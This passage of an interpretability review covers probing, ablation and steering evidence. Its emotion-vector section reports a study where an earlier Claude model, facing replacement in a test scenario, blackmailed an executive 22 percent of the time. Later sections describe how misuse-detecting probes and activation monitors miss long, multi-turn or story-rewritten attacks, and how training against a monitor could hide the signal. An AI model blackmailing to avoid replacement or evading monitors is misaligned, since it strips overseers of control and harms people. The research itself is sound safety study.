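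Language models can compensate for an ablation within a single run. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, a later one often made up for part of the loss. Similarly, in the task with two names, GPT-2 has backup heads that can copy the right name when the usual heads are missing. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads in several families of models on ordinary text. The models repaired only part of the damage, and how much they repaired varied greatly from one prompt to another.

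Rushing and Nanda traced part of this repair to the rescaling in the final LayerNorm, just before the model predicts a word, which requires no backup component. Suppose the activations before this step are (3, 4), where a larger first number makes the right answer more likely, and one head contributes 1 of the 3. Ignoring the subtraction of the mean, rescaling the vector to length 1 turns the 3 into 0.6. Without the head, the activations are (2, 4). If the scale stayed the same, the first number would become 0.4, but the new vector is shorter, so rescaling gives about 0.45. Rescaling has recovered about a quarter of the loss, although no other head has changed.

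Researchers can separate these effects with simultaneous interventions. To measure what a head contributes directly, they can ablate it while holding all later heads and the final scale at their values from the normal run. To test whether a group of heads is necessary, they can ablate the head together with its suspected backups. Larger ablations do more damage of every kind, as iterative nullspace projection did in BERT, so researchers should compare the result with ablations of other groups of heads of the same size.

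## What the cases share, where they differ, and what would show that a feature is used

In most of the cases so far, a good fit suggested a strong claim, but a further test supported only a weaker one. The last column of the table gives the strongest claim the evidence still supports.

| What researchers fitted | How good the fit was | What the further test found | Claim that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
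| 25 vision networks to macaque IT | Correlations of 0.54 to 0.61 | A new background cut explained variance by more than half in four networks | Networks and IT share some information about pictures |
| Recurrent networks to mouse entorhinal cells | Nearly 100% of the noise ceiling for the best | Deleting its grid-like units hardly affected its performance | Its activations can reproduce the cells' maps |
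| GPT2-XL to scans of people reading | 100% of explainable variance | A model with no information about words did better | Both respond to word meaning |
| Two ResNet-50s to face-selective neurons | Nearly equal R² at many sites | Designed images controlled firing with correlations of 0.86 and 0.47 in one monkey | The robust network better predicts what excites these neurons |
| Probes for phrase boundaries in BERT | 83 to 85% accuracy | Removal did no damage | The boundaries are decodable |
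| Probe for part of speech in BERT | 89.5% accuracy | Gentle removal cut word accuracy from 94 to 65% | BERT uses information tied to part of speech |
| OLS probe for birth year in Llama-2-7B | 93% of variance on the fitted data | Swaps along it did nothing, but swaps along a ridge direction halved the error | Llama uses birth years, but the OLS direction is a poor guide to how |
| Two truth probes in Llama-2-13B | Similar accuracy | Effects on answers of 0.13 and 0.77 after training on cities | Some truth-probe directions affect True/False answers |
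| A direction in a GPT-2 MLP to the results of swaps | 46.7% drop in preference for the right name | 13.5% without the part that cannot affect the output | Little about what the MLP normally does |

The alternative to the favoured brain model was another architecture for IT, a list of sentence positions for the reading data, and a second ResNet-50 for face-selective cortex. When a probe performs well, the alternative to consider is that the network contains the information but doesn't use it. The probe's accuracy on ordinary inputs cannot rule this out, because a network that doesn't use the information could have the same activations as one that does.

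A more flexible mapping allows more competing explanations to pass the test, whether the mapping is a regression over thousands of units, a large nonlinear probe or a reversible transformation. Restricting the mapping helps only if there is some reason to think the restricted version is right.

The data can also leave some weights almost undetermined, such as those for fine ripples in photographs or for directions in which Llama's activations vary little. Testing an image designed from the fitted weights, or editing activations along those weights, can reveal errors that a test on new data of the same kind would miss.

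The failures don't all have the same cause, though. GPT2-XL's perfect score was due in large part to a poor split between training and test data, which researchers could have caught without any intervention. Nobody has settled why the entorhinal score was so high.

### Recording, rerunning and editing

AI researchers have much better access to their subject than neuroscientists do. They can record every activation, run the same input again with one number changed, and compare the outputs. A neuroscientist records a small sample of neurons, cannot repeat a trial exactly, and can rarely change one signal without disturbing others. This difference helps explain why only the AI rows of the table end in claims about what a system uses.

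Complete access makes such tests possible but does not replace them. Biologists have mapped every neuron and connection in the worm *C. elegans*, but He and colleagues point out that the map alone did not explain how the worm behaves. Luo Lab's *how emotions affect llms* makes a similar point about language models, whose components can all be inspected even though "the principles of their collective function are unclear".

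Linear decodability is also stronger evidence in a language model than in a brain that the system could use a feature. Attention heads and MLPs first multiply the residual stream, usually after rescaling it, by a weight matrix, so a single unit could read any direction that a linear probe finds there. A brain may have no cell that receives input from all the neurons a decoder combines.

### Does the architecture explain why linear methods work?

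In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) turn this observation into a theorem. They assume that layers add their outputs to the residual stream, that the same weights apply at every position in the text, and that two kinds of component read from the stream linearly: the part of an attention head that carries information from one position to another, and the output layer, which computes a score for each word.

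Saurez and colleagues call a feature communicable if different contexts can share the same value of it, as "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower" do, and if some weighted sum of a linear reader's outputs recovers that value. If h is the activations, W the reader's matrix and φ the weights of the sum, the recovered value is φᵀWh, which is the same as w·h with w = Wᵀφ. Two contexts with the same value must then have the same w·h, so their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. Saurez and colleagues conclude that the information about the feature lies in a subspace that doesn't depend on the context.

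The proof is short because the definition already contains most of the conclusion. A communicable feature is one that a linear readout can recover, and the theorem adds that the same readout works in every context. The condition is also very easy to meet at the output layer. A language model scores far more words than its activations have dimensions, so some weighted sum of the scores will normally reproduce any linear readout of the final activations. Even a property that the model ignores would count as communicable if a probe could read it. The argument doesn't show that the model itself computes the sum φ.

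Their experiment is more informative. They trained a two-layer transformer on modular division, with a nonlinear network in place of the usual linear output layer. The transformer reached about 95 percent validation accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20 percent. In some runs the network happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, and then the linear probe succeeded too. So a network can use information that a linear probe mostly misses, if the layers that read it are nonlinear.

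Ordinary transformers also have components that read activations nonlinearly. An attention head multiplies activations together to determine which positions it reads from, and Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not cover features that work this way. Within each MLP, many units can jointly respond to something that no single weighted sum recovers.

They also found that a word's own activations point roughly along the direction for its concept. In LLaMA3-8B, the best attention head could sort descriptions of five countries with 83 percent accuracy, without any training, by comparing them with the activations for the countries' names. This is good evidence of linear structure, but it shows only that the concept can be decoded from the activations. The architecture gives a reason to expect that later layers could read a linear feature, but it doesn't show that they do.

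### Networks with known answers

A researcher who tries an interpretability method on GPT-2 has no answer sheet. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer. A benchmark called InterpBench avoids the problem by building transformers whose circuits are known in advance:

1. Someone writes a short program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer.
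2. A compiler called Tracr turns the program into a transformer's weights.
3. A further round of training produces a new transformer that keeps the same computation and circuit but has weights more like those of an ordinary trained model.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) adds descriptions of what 163 components do in 84 such circuits, so an explanation can be marked right or wrong.

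These networks test whether a method finds the parts that matter. Testing whether it also rejects information that doesn't matter requires networks that contain decodable information they don't use. The small networks B and C from the tests with known targets are the simplest example. Only C uses x₂, so a method that gives the same result for x₂ in both has failed. One could make a harder version by adding a variable to a RASP program that is computed but never used, then checking that the variable is still decodable after the final round of training.

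Passing such a test is only a minimum requirement, because a network built from a short program may have little of the redundancy and self-repair that complicate interventions in large models.

### A standard of evidence

The following order puts the cheaper checks first, and each step makes the results of later ones easier to interpret.

1. A probe predicts the property on held-out inputs better than simple baselines do. The baselines should include the input's words and positions, and the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. Otherwise the accuracy may come from the input or from the probe. Some of the inputs should also break the property's usual correlations.
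2. The method separates used from unused features in networks with known answers. Every later verdict depends on the method, so researchers should know how often it is wrong.
3. Edits of increasing size change the output by increasing amounts, within the range that the activations naturally cover, and by more than random directions of equal size. A gradual effect is harder to explain as general damage. Staying within the natural range guards against pathways that normally lie dormant. Random directions show what any disturbance of that size would do, though directions for unrelated properties are a harder comparison, because the model is more likely to respond to them.
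4. The edits are selective, leaving other properties and unrelated behaviour alone. If they don't, a correlated feature may be responsible.
5. Removing the information harms the behaviour. Adding it shows that the model can respond to it, whereas removing it tests whether the model normally depends on it. If nothing happens, researchers need to look for copies and backups before they conclude that the model doesn't use the information.
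6. The claimed role predicts what the edits will do on new inputs and in new tasks. An edit that works only on the inputs used to find it may have memorised a way to produce one answer.
7. Researchers can trace the path from the feature to the output, by finding which later parts read it and showing that the effect disappears when they block those parts. Otherwise the edit may work through a route that the model doesn't use on its own.

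Successful edits and removals support the claim that the model uses the feature. Tracing the path goes further and begins to describe the mechanism.

Much of this agrees with a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, who also recommend ablations, swaps, control behaviours and random comparisons of matched size. Their necessity score is

1 − (performance after removal / original performance)

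For the gentle removal of part-of-speech information from BERT, it is 1 − 65/94, or 0.31, compared with about 0 for random directions. Barez and colleagues' specificity score divides the size of an edit's effect on the target behaviour by the sum of its effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. If an edit changes the target by 0.30 and each of four controls by 0.05, the score is 0.30/0.50, or 0.6. With eight such controls, the same edit would score 0.43, so the score means little without the list of controls. They warn that their metrics are not the only correct ones and that any pass mark may be somewhat arbitrary.

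### Emotion vectors in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) both probed and steered Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from their own company, Anthropic, to learn whether it has internal representations of emotions such as calm and desperation, and whether these affect its behavior. They do not claim that the model feels anything.

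The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, each about a character who feels that emotion. They averaged the activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. To reduce confounds, they projected out the directions along which activations vary most in emotionally neutral text. The result for each emotion is a kind of difference in means.

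In one experiment, the model chose between pairs of activities drawn from a set of 64, and the researchers turned its choices into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. The activation of the "blissful" vector on an activity correlated with the activity's rating at 0.71, and that of the "hostile" vector at −0.74. The researchers then added one vector at a time to the activations for half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised their ratings by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by an average of 303. By the usual Elo formula, if the model had chosen an activity half the time against some rival, it would now choose it about 77 percent of the time with "blissful" added and 15 percent with "hostile" added.

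In another experiment, the model played a company's email assistant that learns an executive is about to restrict or replace it and is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of the model because the final one recognised the test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone. In one scenario, the unsteered model blackmailed the executive 22 percent of the time. The rate rose when the researchers added the "desperate" vector and fell when they subtracted it. The "calm" vector had the opposite effect.

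| Step | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction against baselines | Partly | The vectors respond to situations that never name the emotion, but the researchers expect a simple text-embedding model to find a similar arrangement of emotions |
| Known answers | Needs other networks | Nobody knows the right answer for Claude |
| Graded, natural, controlled edits | Partly | Blackmail rates follow the strength of the edit, and vectors of equal strength have different effects on preferences, but some edits are very large |
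| Selectivity | Partly | The preference edits apply only to chosen activities, but emotions could affect almost any behaviour |
| Removal | Partly | Subtracting a vector lowers blackmail, but subtraction can overshoot |
| Prediction of new results | Mostly | Correlations measured beforehand predict the effects of steering |
| Path to the output | For word choice only | "Desperate" directly favours words such as "urgent", which does not explain a decision to blackmail |

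The most impressive result is that, across 35 emotion vectors, the correlation between a vector's natural activation and the model's preferences predicted how far steering with that vector would shift those preferences (r = 0.85). General damage from steering would be very unlikely to produce this pattern.

But the 35 vectors are not independent tests. The largest principal component of the emotion vectors mainly separates pleasant from unpleasant emotions, and a single direction of that kind might produce most of the correlation. To show that the model uses "blissful" specifically, and not just pleasantness, an experiment would have to compare it with equally pleasant emotions.

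The preference edits were also half as long as a typical activation, at each of several layers. One emotion probably makes up much less of an activation in ordinary use. The blackmail edits are more convincing because they were at most a tenth as long as a typical activation. Even so, the strongest subtraction of "calm" often led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which the researchers did not count as blackmail.

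Selectivity is hard to judge here because the claimed role is so broad. The researchers also link emotion vectors to flattery and to cheating on tasks, so a specificity score that used those behaviours as controls would count predicted effects as a lack of specificity. Arithmetic or factual recall would be better controls.

The experiments are good evidence that these directions can change what the model prefers and how often it uses blackmail. They are weaker evidence that desperation explains the blackmail that occurs without steering. The "desperate" vector was more active on prompts that led to more blackmail, but that comparison used only six versions of the prompt, which may have differed in other ways.

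The same work includes a probe that passed only the first step. The researchers trained a logistic probe to identify which of 15 emotions a character felt, even when the character hid it. Its accuracy on held-out dialogues ranged from 39 to 83 percent, depending on the scenario, compared with 7 percent for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little to do with emotion. The researchers therefore did not treat the probe as evidence of a lasting emotional state.

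### Probes as detectors

A probe can be a good detector even if the model never uses the feature the probe detects, just as a doctor can detect an infection from a fever without showing that the fever causes the other symptoms. The probe must still predict reliably when conditions change.

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that estimates how much of a task remains. It uses the activations of π₀.₅, a model that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. The probe fitted well, with an R² of 0.95. But when the researchers tried to advance its reading by a fifth of the task, the change disappeared from probe readings in later layers, and the robot's actions did not become those of the later moment. This is a demanding test of use, because the cameras still showed the earlier scene, and even a model that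 used its progress estimate might reasonably act on the images.

The probe was still useful for detecting failures. Suppose a task normally takes 100 steps. After 60 steps, about 0.4 of the task should remain, so a reading of 0.7 suggests the robot is stuck. This rule was competitive with detectors trained on labelled failures. But the probe gave nearly the same readings when the researchers changed the object named in the instruction, so it would probably miss a robot that was making good progress on the wrong task.

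A detector can fail almost completely when conditions change. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 14 percent of short attacks but 99 percent of those hidden in very long prompts. Averaging over a long prompt dilutes the signal. If 100 tokens score 10 and another 900,000 score 0, the mean is about 0.001.

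The probe they selected for further tests instead takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. It missed 3 percent of the long attacks and flagged 1.2 percent of harmless long prompts. It still missed 26 percent of attacks spread over several turns and 42 percent of those rewritten as stories by another model. Sending only the uncertain cases, about 8 percent of the total, to a language model gave a lower error than using either the probe or the language model alone. These findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

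*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor, a small recurrent network that reads the activations of Beam, a large model from Reflection AI, at every token. The researchers divided long agent sessions into chunks, used a language model to label each chunk as harmful or harmless, and set the alarm threshold to flag at most 5 percent of harmless validation sessions. On the test set, the monitor caught 93.1 percent of harmful chunks and flagged 5.44 percent of harmless sessions. A language model that read the text, with its threshold set the same way, caught 72.7 percent of the harmful chunks.

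With the same thresholds, the results on outside data varied:

- On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, it flagged only 0.56 percent.
- On single requests about cyberattacks, it caught 78.7 percent and flagged 5.73 percent of harmless security questions.
- In a replay of recorded attacks on Beam, it cut the share that succeeded without an alarm from 8.27 to 0.56 percent. The attacker had not known about the monitor, so a determined one might do better.

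Whether such error rates are acceptable depends on how rare misuse is. Suppose one session in 1,000 is harmful and a monitor catches 93 percent of those. If it also flags 0.56 percent of harmless sessions, about 14 percent of its alarms are correct, but if it flags 5.44 percent of them, fewer than 2 percent of its alarms are correct.

Choosing where to place a probe also does not require proof that the model uses the feature. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) estimate which words the activations at each position tend to produce, and place the probe where words related to the target are most likely. In a model that was planning moves through a maze, a linear probe trained at random positions predicted the next move with 75 percent accuracy at the positions this method chose, compared with 66 percent at random positions and 25 percent for guessing. They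 do not claim that the model uses the information the probe detects.

Barez and colleagues list early detection and triage among the proper uses of probes, but they do not include judging a model's safety from probe results alone. An alert from a probe-based monitor can justify stopping a session for review, but the absence of an alert is poor evidence that the model is safe.

Evidence that the model uses a feature could still help developers build a more durable probe. If the model doesn't need the information a probe reads, further training can break the probe without changing the model's behaviour, as in Braun and colleagues' simulations. Developers who use a probe as a monitor should therefore retest it after every update to the model. They should be especially careful about training the model against the monitor, because that training could hide the signal without removing the behaviour.
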